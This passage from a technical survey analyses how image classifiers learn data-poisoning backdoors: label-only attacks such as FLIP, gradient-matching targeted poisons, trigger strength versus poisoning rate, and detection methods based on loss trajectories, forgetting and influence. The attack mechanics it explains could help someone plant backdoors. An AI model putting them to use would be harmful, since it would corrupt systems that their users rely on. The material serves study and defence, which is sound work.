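An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only false labels. FLIP, an attack from 2023, leaves every training image unchanged, so the trigger never appears in the training set. The attacker first trains models on an ordinary backdoored copy of the data and records how their parameters change. The attacker then uses optimisation to search for labels on the original images that would make a new network's parameters change in the same way. Finally, the attacker relabels the images for which this search most favours a wrong class.

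*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced the FLIP attack on CIFAR-10 by changing 1,500 training labels, or 3%. The trained network assigned 99.7% of source-class test images to the attacker's class when faint stripes were added to them, and its accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points. With a small corner patch as the trigger, the attack worked on 32.4% of images, compared with 99.9% in the original FLIP paper.

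In the attack on dogs and cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels were on dogs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". A person checking the dataset would see dogs labelled "cat", a mistake that human annotators also make. Each sample is individually just mislabelled, but together they push the network towards a rule that no single sample shows. Poisoned samples therefore act together in training because their updates share a direction, and a visible common pattern is only the simplest way to produce this.

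Dey and Islam also tried to find the changed labels by comparing each image's label with those of its 20 nearest neighbours. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random changed label as more suspicious than a random unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.546 with the internal features of the network trained on the changed labels, and 0.967 with features from a public image model that had never seen the labels. Training had evidently moved the features of many relabelled dogs close to those of cats. Memorising random errors might have the same effect, so the attack's success on new images distinguishes FLIP from ordinary label noise better than this result does.

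### Rare samples

A rare sample belongs to a small subgroup, such as a few penguins among the birds. It is correctly labelled and resembles the rest of its subgroup, so if the shared-rule explanation is right, the network should learn small subgroups later than large ones. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, using images from CIFAR-100. They formed 20 broad classes, each with five subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images, and repeated the experiment with the sizes assigned to different subgroups. How early the network learned an image for good depended strongly on the size of its subgroup. Because the sizes were reassigned between runs, the result was not simply due to the smaller subgroups being harder to recognise.

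Learning time was less useful than forgetting time for telling rare images from mislabelled ones. When Maini and colleagues gave 10% of CIFAR-10 images random false labels, the network learned many of those images at the same time as correctly labelled ones. They then continued training on a second set of images and recorded when the network forgot the first set. It forgot mislabelled images quickly and rare ones slowly. For detecting false labels, forgetting time had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures taken during the first phase of training.

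Mislabelled samples are forgotten quickly because the second set contradicts them. It contains many correctly labelled horses, which conflict with a memorised horse labelled "bird", but probably no other penguins that would conflict with the label on a penguin. Rare samples can also be forgotten early, however. In a network trained to tell horses from airplanes, the first images forgotten included horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds, because the network had come to rely on the background and the new data reinforced that reliance.

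Maini and colleagues did not include triggers, but their method could be extended to test how a network fits a mislabelled horse image that carries a trigger patch. If the network has learned to associate the patch with the false label, it should forget that label slowly during further training on clean images, because those images do not contain the patch. If it has memorised the individual image, it should forget the false label about as quickly as any other labelling error. The speed of forgetting could therefore distinguish the two cases, even for images whose earlier loss trajectories were identical.

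Rare samples also make poisoned samples harder to detect. According to *RPP* (2026), existing detection methods miss more poisoned samples and wrongly flag more clean ones when some classes are much smaller than others. The model has few similar examples to learn from in a small class, so even ordinary images from that class may have unusual training records.

### Out-of-distribution samples and Metadata Archaeology

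An out-of-distribution sample might be a photograph of a house number in CIFAR-10. How quickly a network learns such images should depend on their labels as well as their appearance, so being out-of-distribution does not by itself imply a particular loss trajectory. If 500 house numbers all had the label "bird", digits would predict "bird" much as the patch does, and the network would probably learn them early. If their labels were random, the network would have to memorise them.

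Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, compared several of these groups within the same training run. They prepared sets of 250 training examples whose type they knew:

- typical images, which networks usually classify correctly even when they have not trained on them
- atypical images, which networks usually get wrong in that situation
- images with added random noise that people can mostly still recognise
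- images with random labels
- pure noise with random labels
- out-of-distribution images

One method classifies an unknown training example by comparing its loss trajectory with those of examples whose type is known, then assigns it the most common type among the 20 closest. It measures closeness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the losses at each epoch.

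A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet learned typical images fastest, noisy images more slowly and images with random labels slowest, and this order held throughout training. A method that used these training trajectories to identify an example's type was about 82% accurate on held-out examples of known type, when tested on the four types that were easiest to separate. Accuracy fell to about 78% when out-of-distribution images and images with random labels were added, because the trajectories of these two types overlapped.

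We would expect that overlap if the out-of-distribution images also had labels that the network could not infer from anything the images shared. An image can be hard to fit because its label is wrong or because it does not belong in the dataset, and the loss trajectories can be nearly the same in both cases. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when two types of sample have similar trajectories.

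Their experiments contained no backdoors. Alex and colleagues, who adapted the method into a backdoor defence called BaDLoss, tracked poisoned and clean samples but no separate out-of-distribution group. Studies that follow both poisoned and out-of-distribution samples in the same training run are hard to find, so any comparison between them is largely inference. Judging by the loss curves for strong and weak triggers, images poisoned with strong triggers should fall near the typical images, and those with weak triggers near the randomly labelled or out-of-distribution ones. Comparing published curves from separate papers is not a safe way to test these predictions, because the datasets and networks differ.

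### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

If out-of-distribution images with a common label can behave like a backdoor, the difference between a backdoor and an odd but honest pattern in the data may not lie in the data at all. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue for roughly this position. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A feature is any property that an image either has or lacks. "Contains the patch" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears".
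2. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the network's prediction towards "cat".
3. Some features work as triggers without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.
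4. Statistical methods for finding corrupted data rely on knowing what clean data look like, for example that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.
5. Without further assumptions, then, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature. Every defence assumes something about the clean data, the trigger or its effect on the network.

Premises 2 and 3 show that some triggers can pass for natural features, but not that every trigger does. A person who saw the same checkerboard square in the corner of 500 photographs would have good reason to be suspicious. But that suspicion relies on outside knowledge of how photographs normally look, which is the kind of assumption a defender needs, according to the argument.

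Khaddaj and colleagues choose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength through the effect of adding one more example. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with a certain feature when exactly k training images have that feature. The output here is the margin by which the network favours the image's assigned label. The strength of the feature at k is then

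s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of training images. They compare each feature's strength, s, at a fixed fraction of that number, usually half. They argue that a successful attack must raise g from a low value with no poisoned images to a high value with all of them, so s must be large somewhere in between. They also argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

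To check the assumption, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. In seven cases, estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, with false labels on 5% of the images, the AUROC was only 0.61. Each subset contained about 1,235 poisoned images, and adding another made no difference because the network had already learned the trigger thoroughly. When the subsets were reduced to 30% of the dataset, the AUROC rose to 0.99. The method can fail in this way because its justification shows only that strength must be large at some number of poisoned images, which may not be the number at which it is measured.

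Strength in this sense also differs from learning speed. Measuring strength means comparing finished networks that trained on different numbers of poisoned images, whereas speed is how many epochs a network takes to fit those images within one run. A backdoor can be strong but slow to learn, as in Narcissus, where a few poisoned images had a large effect on the finished network even though the network was slow to fit them. Such backdoors are evidence against using strength to predict loss curves, but they don't contradict the definition of strength.

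### Watermarks as backdoors that nobody planted

Watermarks in ordinary datasets are a good test of this argument. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images of "granny smith" apples. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) counts 90 with a watermark, 53 of them from the same stock-photo agency. Those 53 are about 0.004% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, but a classifier trained on the dataset still learned to associate text with the class.

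Researchers had linked Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's "carton" class, but Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found in *Mark My Words* that the watermarks also affect network outputs for other classes, such as "monitor", "broom" and "apron". They added random Chinese characters to 998 images and compared the outputs of 20 widely used networks with and without the characters. Nearly all the networks had some sensitive classes, and one had 285 out of 1,000. The paper also cites an earlier measurement in which transparent Chinese watermarks lowered performance on ImageNet's validation images by 10.6% on average.

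A network relies more on a watermark when more images carry it, as with a trigger. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the zebra images. When 25% of the zebra images had the watermark, it was already among the image regions that most influenced the prediction, but it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. When all of them had it, the network relied only on the watermark and classified every image without one as a horse.

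None of these papers gives loss trajectories for the watermarked images, so their learning speed has to be inferred. The network can fit a watermarked apple by its shape and colour, so its loss should fall at about the same rate as that of other apples, even while the network also learns the watermark. Under Khaddaj and colleagues' definition, the watermark should be a fairly weak feature, because the network would classify most of these apples correctly without having seen any other watermarked ones. A patch on falsely labelled horses would be a much stronger feature, and relying on their assumption would identify the right images.

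The assumption is less likely to hold for a rare subgroup that the network cannot recognise from other examples. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each additional photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A search for the strongest feature might flag those dogs in a dataset without any poison. If an attacker copied the stock agency's watermark onto another 53 correctly labelled apple images, the two sets would be the same kind of data, and telling them apart would require a record of where each image came from.

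## Gradients, influence and internal representations during training

A loss curve shows when a network fits a poisoned sample, but not how training on that sample changes the network's other outputs. Researchers can use gradients to estimate that effect one step at a time.

### The effect of one training step

When a network with parameters θ trains on a single example z, gradient descent moves the parameters from θ to θ − η · g(z). Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to all the parameters, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step.

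Over such a short distance, the loss on any other example z′ changes almost linearly. The change is therefore roughly the gradient on z′ times the movement of the parameters:

change in L(z′) ≈ −η · g(z) · g(z′)

The product of the two gradients is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If it is positive, the gradients point in similar directions and the step on z lowers the loss on z′, while if it is negative, the step raises that loss. For a patched horse and a patched truck, both labelled "bird", the dot product should be positive because they share the patch. For the same patched horse and an unpatched horse labelled "horse", it is probably negative.

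Garima and colleagues checked this approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. With batches of 128, each example contributes 1/128 of the step. Optimisers other than plain gradient descent need a modified formula.

In their method, if the network trains on one example at a time, the exact changes in the loss on z′ from all training examples add up to the total fall in that loss. Suppose the loss on a new patched truck, measured against the label "bird", falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The contributions of all 50,000 training images add up to 2.2. Clean trucks will mostly have contributed negative amounts, so the 500 patched images had to outweigh them.

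The contribution of a group of poisoned samples is approximately the sum of its members' contributions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use this approximation in *TraceGuard* for models trained on image-text pairs. They conclude that the effect of a small poisoned group depends on how often its pattern occurs and on whether its members' gradients reinforce or cancel one another.

### Why a fitted sample has little further effect

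The length of a gradient depends on the residual. A classifier first computes a score a for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The cross-entropy loss for the label y is therefore

L = −a_y + ln(sum of exp(a_k) over all classes k)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the label's own score is p_y − 1, the negative of the residual, and the derivative with respect to any other score is that class's probability. These ten derivatives form a vector r. By the chain rule, the gradient on every parameter is a weighted sum of the entries of r, so it shrinks as they do.

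The last layer gives the clearest picture. Each score there is a weighted sum of features h, the numbers that the previous layer computes for the image. For the weights of that layer, the dot product splits into two factors:

g(z) · g(z′) = (r · r′) × (h · h′)

Two images therefore affect each other strongly when both have large residuals, their labels push the scores in the same direction, and their features are similar. If either image has a residual near zero, the effect is small no matter how similar their features are.

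At the start of training on ten classes, a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a probability of 0.10 on the label and a residual of 0.90. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.99 and a residual of 0.01. If nothing else changes, the sample's gradient shrinks about 90-fold between the two. Its effect on the loss of another sample that the network has fitted equally well shrinks roughly 8,000-fold (90 × 90), because both residuals have shrunk.

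Earlier updates still affect the parameters, which equal their starting values plus the sum of all the steps so far. A small gradient later in training does not undo the steps from epoch 1. Undoing them would take other gradients or a penalty on large weights. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes this accumulation in a simplified model, where the poison's influence on the learned parameters grows as a power of training time.

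In the bird example, the patched images' share of the total residual can change greatly during training. At the start, the 500 patched images make up 1% of the data and 1% of the total residual. Suppose that the average clean image later has a residual of 0.05. The patched images then make up only 0.2% of the total if the network has learned the patch and their average residual is 0.01, but 17% if it still ignores the patch and their average is 0.99. A backdoor that the network has not yet learned therefore accounts for a growing share of the residual as the network fits the clean data, which helps explain how a few slowly learned samples can eventually have an effect. Whether the network learns a working trigger or only memorises the patched images as exceptions also depends on the direction of the gradients, which this calculation leaves out.

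### Gradients recorded during backdoor training

Wu and colleagues recorded two properties of the gradients in every epoch of training with the Blended attack. The first was the norm, or length, of the average gradient, calculated separately for poisoned and clean samples. The second was the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which for a single parameter is the square of the mean gradient across samples divided by the gradient's variance. It is high when the gradients of most samples have the same sign, so that they change the parameter in the same direction.

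The poisoned samples had a much larger average gradient than the clean samples, and their signal-to-noise ratio stayed higher for a long period. An average gradient can be large because the samples have large residuals, because their gradients point in similar directions and so cancel less, or both. Neither measurement therefore shows that each poisoned image had a large gradient.

In runs with more poisoned samples or a stronger trigger, the poisoned samples had a smaller gradient norm and a smaller signal-to-noise ratio. Wu and colleagues attribute this to easier learning. The residual formula supports their explanation for the norm, since the network fits strongly poisoned samples sooner and their gradients then shrink. A defender who looks only for large gradients late in training could therefore overlook the most effective backdoors.

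The formula does not fully explain the lower signal-to-noise ratio. If all the residuals in a group shrank by the same factor, so would the average and the spread, and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio may fall because, after the network has fitted most of the group, a few difficult images supply most of the remaining gradient, and these have less in common. Gradients recorded for individual images could test this.

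### Changing the weight of the poison

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied the effect of poisoned samples by changing how much they count. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned samples by a weight β and found the parameters that minimise

clean loss + β · poisoned loss + λ · penalty on large weights

The weight β sets how much the poisoned samples count in training, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on new triggered images against β. Cinà and colleagues describe a steep curve as fast learning, but the curve shows how the loss changes with β, not over training epochs, and each point comes from a separately trained classifier.

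The slope at β = 0 measures how strongly the first small amount of poison affects the classifier. For a classifier at the minimum of its loss, it equals

−g(triggered test images) · H⁻¹ · g(poisoned training images)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how quickly that loss rises when the parameters move. The formula is the one-step influence with H⁻¹ in place of the learning rate. It describes the classifier's shift to a new minimum instead of the effect of a single step, so the poison moves the classifier furthest in directions where the loss on the clean data rises slowly.

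This slope also equals the sum of the influence functions over every pair of a poisoned training image and a triggered test image. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how the finished model's loss would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Cinà and colleagues tested simple classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or airplanes and frogs, with 1%, 10% or 20% of the training samples poisoned. The curves were steeper with more poisoned samples, patches twice as wide, or more visible patterns. They were also steeper for more complex models, meaning those with a weaker penalty on large weights. When the models were complex enough, the loss on clean images stayed almost constant while the loss on triggered images fell.

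Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images but a weak backdoor. Linear classifiers had to increase the size of their weights to learn the trigger, and a strong penalty on large weights prevented this. The range of such settings shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible. When Cinà and colleagues examined the seven training images that most influenced a prediction, many carried the trigger if the model was complex, but not if it was simple.

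They also fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks on ten ImageNet classes. The attack trained each network to output the class after the correct one in the list whenever an image carried the trigger, so the network also had to recognise the original object. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

| Network | Poisoning rate | Training for 10 epochs | Training for 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
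| ResNet-18 | 5% | 41.6% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 94.4% | 95.1% |

The longer runs clearly strengthened the backdoor at 5% poison but added less than one percentage point at 15%. This agrees with the loss curves, where higher poisoning rates produced faster learning. The larger network learned the backdoor better in every comparison, although the two networks differ in more than size.

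The slope predicted backdoor success less well for these deep networks. The exact formula for the slope is unstable in deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated it by comparing the loss at β = 0 with the loss at a small value of β. They then rescaled it so that 0 means no learning and 1 means an infinitely steep fall in loss. For the ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs, with β at 0.01, the rescaled slope was 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, although the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images at one rate and 88% at the other. A network's sensitivity to a small amount of poison therefore need not determine how well the final backdoor works.

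### Targeted poisons agree with the target but not with one another

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to lower the model's loss on one test image paired with a false label. According to the one-step formula, the attacker can do this with training images whose gradients resemble the gradient of the target with that false label. Each step on those images then has roughly the same effect as a step on the mislabelled target. Gradient matching, also known as Witches' Brew, uses this method and keeps the training images' labels correct.

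In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) took 500 CIFAR-10 images that this attack had altered and searched for the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. When the network trained from scratch, that subset contained only 8% of the images, or about 40. In transfer learning, where the victim trains only the last layer of an existing network, it contained about 90%.

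Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of parameters being trained. Training from scratch updates all of them, and a faint change to a photograph can rarely make a gradient with that many values match the target's. The gradient of a single layer has far fewer values, so it is easier to match.

During training, the gradients of the effective images moved away from those of their own class and towards the target's. After a few epochs, before the attack took effect, they also differed strongly from one another. Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to the attacker starting from different photographs. The ineffective images remained in larger groups within their class. A later section covers Yang and colleagues' filter, which uses the isolation of the effective images.

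These gradients can approach the same target without approaching one another, as a calculation with 40 gradients of equal length shows. Suppose each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and that their remaining parts are all at right angles to one another. Any two of them then have a similarity of only 0.09. Averaging them keeps the shared part but shrinks most of the rest, so the average has a similarity of 0.89 with the target's gradient.

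Backdoor samples should agree with one another and with new triggered images, which makes the samples largely interchangeable. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li et al., 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a BadNets backdoor remained after retraining without a random half of the poisoned samples.

Their own experiment with Witches' Brew gave a very different result. They identified 19.4% of the altered images in CIFAR-10, and retraining without those reduced the attack's success from 100% to zero, while retraining without the other 80.6% left it at 100%. This independently supports the finding that a minority of the images causes nearly all of the attack's effect, though they chose the images by another method and did not look for the smallest possible set.

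Loss does not reliably identify the images in that minority. When Yang and colleagues dropped the training images with the highest loss or lowest confidence, they removed mainly clean ones. The altered images have correct labels, so the network can fit them reasonably well while their gradients still push the target towards the wrong class.

### Some targets are much easier to poison than others

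The success of a targeted attack also depends on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to attack 100 airplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the other nine classes, for a total of 900 attacks, and repeated every attack from eight random starts. Each attack altered 1% of the training data.

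The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks had a rate close to that. About 59% worked from all eight starts, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of attempts.

Xu and colleagues found that the target's history in clean training predicts much of this difference. They trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs each and, after every epoch, recorded whether the network classified the target correctly. The target's ergodic prediction accuracy is the share of these 4,000 predictions that were correct. Attacks on targets with low accuracy succeeded 93.8% of the time on average. For targets with high accuracy, the average fell as low as 47.3% for some of the attacker's chosen classes.

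A target whose prediction keeps changing during clean training probably lies close to a boundary between classes, so a small change in the parameters can push it across. The residual alone would suggest that confidently classified targets are easier to change. If the network is very confident that an image shows an airplane, the residual against the label "frog" is close to one, so a well-matched training step has a large effect. But the image is also much further from the boundary, and training on clean airplanes probably keeps moving it back.

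Xu and colleagues define a poisoning distance to predict which false class is easiest. They take a model trained on clean data, compute the gradient of the target's loss against the false label, and find the smallest single step along it that changes the prediction to that label. This is the one-step formula with a perfect poison, whose gradient equals the target's. Computing the distance requires no record of training or actual attack. A real attacker has to approximate that gradient with altered photographs, so the distance ranks targets by difficulty but does not predict how many epochs an attack will take.

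Their results cover only attacks without a trigger. The difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the trigger the attacker chooses, and the choice of test image matters much less when a patch works on almost any image.

### How the network represents poisoned images

The last-layer formula depends on features as well as residuals, and features change during training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the features in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated the mutual information between the last hidden layer's features and the input image, and between those features and the network's predicted probabilities.

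In an ordinary network, the mutual information between images and their features would be uninformative because it never changes. Even very similar images produce slightly different features, so the features identify each image exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise inside the network during training to hide these small differences. To check their estimator, they estimated the mutual information between an image and whether it carries the trigger, and got 0.321, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.325.

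They trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs without augmentation and compared the attacker's target class with the other nine classes. Within the target class, they measured poisoned and clean images separately. They poisoned 10% of the images in each class for the attacks that change labels, and 25% of the target class for the clean-label attack LC. The WaNet attack slightly warps the picture.

| Attack | Features of poisoned images early in training | Features late in training | Information about the input at the end |
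|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | quickly form their own cluster | the cluster splits into smaller ones | more than for clean images |
| Blend | quickly form a compact, separate cluster | still separate | almost none |
| WaNet | mixed with clean images | a loose cluster of their own | more than under Blend |
| LC | scattered among clean images | merge into the target class | less than for clean images |

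In Liu and colleagues' explanation of the BadNets result, the network first learns the patch, which groups the poisoned images together. It later also represents the horses and trucks behind the patch, which splits the group. The Blend trigger covers the whole image and weakens its original content, so the network represents little besides the trigger.

The BadNets images also come from all ten classes, so they are more varied than the clean images of one class. That variety might explain some of the extra information, but it cannot explain all of it, because the Blend images come from all ten classes too and ended with almost none.

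BadNets and Blend were among the attacks that networks fitted within two epochs in the 2021 loss curves. But the features of the two attacks developed very differently here, so a fast fall in loss does not determine what the network retains about the poisoned images.

When the label-changing attacks used a tenth as much poison and LC poisoned 10% of the target class, the target class as a whole became nearly indistinguishable from the others by the end of training. The information about the input fell to almost zero for poisoned images under both Blend and WaNet. Under BadNets and LC, the features carried less information about the network's predictions than at the higher rates, which Liu and colleagues interpret as lower confidence. Averaging over the class hides these changes because so few of its images are poisoned.

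The difference in how poisoned and clean samples are learned also depends on the part of the network. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, added a two-layer shortcut alongside a normal image classifier and averaged the two branches' predictions. Under five attacks, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the classifier in the early epochs but lower accuracy on clean images.

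After one epoch of training with BadNets, the poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the features of the shortcut, a simple path through the network that had learned the trigger. In the deeper main branch, they were spread out, often near their true classes. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to the shared trigger, which concentrates the gradient of the poisoned samples on the shortcut. The shortcut makes the separation easy to see, but adding it changes the network, so an ordinary classifier may not separate learning the trigger from learning the classes as neatly.

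### Why influence at the end of training misses poisoned samples

Measuring influence on a misclassified test image often fails to reveal the poisoned samples that caused the error, especially when an investigator has only the finished model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, identify the residual as a main cause. Common influence estimates contain the training sample's gradient, which shrinks with the residual, so they give a low score to any sample the network has fitted well. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

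To demonstrate the problem in an artificially easy case, researchers trained a network to tell 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes apart, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". This network classified every new zero as an airplane, whereas a similar network trained without the zeros classified new ones almost at random. The 150 images therefore clearly determined the result.

Influence functions nevertheless ranked frogs as the most influential training images for a new zero. The network had fitted the zeros so well that their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. Suppose a zero has a residual of 0.0001 and a difficult frog has one of 0.5. The frog then gets a score of the same size with only one five-thousandth of the zero's similarity to the test image.

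Methods that add up influence over the whole run did better, because they include early epochs in which the zeros still had a high loss, but they did not reliably place the zeros among the five most influential images. These methods usually examine only a few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns can make the estimate less accurate. In an experiment by Garima and colleagues, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the influence over the whole run better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small by the end.

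Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected for the penalty by dividing every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. In the experiment with the zeros, this improved a measure of how near the top the poisoned images ranked by up to 25 times. The corrected score reflects how closely a sample's gradient agreed in direction with that of the test image, and no longer estimates how far the sample lowered the loss.

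The standard influence function also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, neither of which is true for most deep networks. Like actual retraining, it shows little effect from removing one of many samples with the same trigger. Small residuals should be less of a problem for a slowly learned backdoor, because its samples keep larger residuals for longer, but the other two problems remain.

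Δ-Influence keeps the finished model and changes the test image instead. The method, from Li and colleagues, starts with one image that the attack has caused the model to misclassify. It works as follows:

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the test image and the label the model gave it.
2. Give the test image a random different label, and blur, recolour or rotate it.
3. Compute all the influences again and record how much each one changed.
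4. Repeat this with many alterations, and flag the training images whose influence falls sharply nearly every time.

Li and colleagues call this fall "influence collapse". The residual formula suggests why changing the label helps. Suppose the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 for both a patched training image and a patched test image. Each image then has an entry of −0.01 in r for the "bird" score, and the product of the two entries is 0.0001. If the investigator relabels the test image "ship", its entry becomes 0.99 and the product becomes about −0.01, which is about a hundred times larger in magnitude and has the opposite sign.

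Clean images of birds also push the model towards "bird", so some of them should react in the same way. This fits an experiment in which Li and colleagues changed only the label. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, they detected 97.5% of the poisoned images, but only 4% of the images they flagged were poisoned. When they also altered the picture, they detected 99.1% of the poisoned images, and 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned.

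The standard influence method that Δ-Influence builds on found 67.1% of the poisoned images, but only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, it would have flagged about 11,600 clean ones, compared with about 2,300 for Δ-Influence. After retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset tested, compared with three of the six for the standard method.

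Targeted poisoning is still hard to trace. On CIFAR-10 with Witches' Brew, only about 3% of the images that Δ-Influence flagged had been altered by the attacker, even though removing the flagged images stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, they found just 8.4% of the altered images, and the attack still succeeded every time. This would be expected if the altered images have gradients similar to the target's but not to one another's. In the same test on CIFAR-100, however, they found 84% of the altered images and stopped the attack, so the altered images' gradients may be more alike there, or one altered image may sometimes be enough to find the rest.

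## Mathematical models of how fast a trigger is learned

To understand why a network learns some triggers before the clean task and others after it, researchers have analysed models simple enough to solve by hand. Some of the resulting theories describe how the weights change during training. Others describe only the weights that a fully trained model reaches, so they can predict whether a backdoor will work, but not the epoch in which it starts to work.

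### An example with two weights

Even a linear classifier with two weights can learn poisoned samples before clean ones, or clean ones first. This example is an illustration and does not describe any real network.

Before the attack, half of the samples have the label +1 and half have −1. The class feature equals s on samples of class +1 and −s on samples of class −1. The trigger feature equals a on a fraction p of the samples, drawn evenly from both classes, and 0 on all the others. The attacker labels every triggered sample +1. The model's output is

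f = w₁ · class feature + w₂ · trigger feature

and its prediction is the sign of f. The loss on a sample is half the squared difference between the label and f. Both weights start at zero, and training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the whole dataset.

Each weight changes at a speed equal to the average, over all samples, of the residual (here the label minus f) times that weight's feature. Half of the triggered samples have a class feature of s and half have −s, so the product of the two features averages to zero and each weight gets its own equation:

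dw₁/dt = (1 − p) · s − s² · w₁

dw₂/dt = p · a − p · a² · w₂

The solutions are

w₁(t) = (1 − p)/s · (1 − e^(−s²·t))

w₂(t) = 1/a · (1 − e^(−p·a²·t))

The model therefore learns the class feature at rate s² and the trigger at rate p · a². Trigger strength a is squared because a stronger trigger increases the gradient on w₂ and also makes each change in w₂ move the output further. The speed is only linear in the poisoning rate p, which affects learning through the average over samples. Doubling the trigger strength therefore speeds up trigger learning as much as quadrupling the number of poisoned samples.

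With s = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the order depends on a:

| Trigger strength a | Rate for the class feature | Rate for the trigger | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | class feature |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | neither |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 | trigger |

The crossover lies at a = s/√p, which is 5 here. It would be about 1.6 at a poisoning rate of 10% and about 22 at 0.05%, the rate in the Narcissus experiment. So the model can learn a trigger of the same strength early at one poisoning rate and late at another, as Alex and colleagues observed with blended noise.

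The same equations show when the attack starts to work on a new sample of class −1. With a = 10, the output on a triggered sample is positive from the start. It rises to 0.48 at time 1.9, then falls towards 0.01 as the class feature gains weight. With a = 2, the output stays negative until about time 115, although the class weight comes within 1% of its final value at about time 18. In this second case, stopping training at time 50 would give a model with good clean accuracy and no working backdoor.

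The calculation assumes that the model has no noise and cannot memorise single samples, and that the class feature and the trigger are uncorrelated. It also draws the poisoned samples evenly from both classes. This keeps the equations separate but prevents the model from fitting every sample exactly, so the trained model outputs 1.99 on triggered samples of class +1 and only 0.01 on those of class −1. In most dirty-label attacks, the attacker would use only class −1. The model could then fit every sample exactly, but the two features would be correlated, and at a = 5 the two equal rates of 0.25 would become 0.225 and 0.275. With cross-entropy loss, the shrinking residual would also slow the growth of both weights over time, but their contributions to the output would still start to grow in proportion to s² and p · a².

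### Timing in a two-layer convolutional network

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, make a similar comparison for a network that learns its own features, and they analyze how it changes during training. Each image in their model consists of patches. One patch contains one of K class features, which is a vector u for one class and −u for the other, and the remaining patches contain random noise. The attacker takes images from outside the target class, replaces a noise patch in each with a trigger vector v, and changes their labels to the target class.

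The network applies a set of filters to every patch and adds up the responses. A filter's response depends on its dot product with the patch, growing cubically when the dot product is small and linearly when it is large. Gradient descent trains only the filters, using binary cross-entropy loss.

Let g be the overlap between a filter and the trigger. At the start, the residual is about one half on every image and the slope of the cubic response is g². Ignoring constants, and writing ρ for the poisoning rate and ‖v‖ for the trigger's length, Li and Liu obtain

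dg/dt ≈ ρ · ‖v‖² · g²

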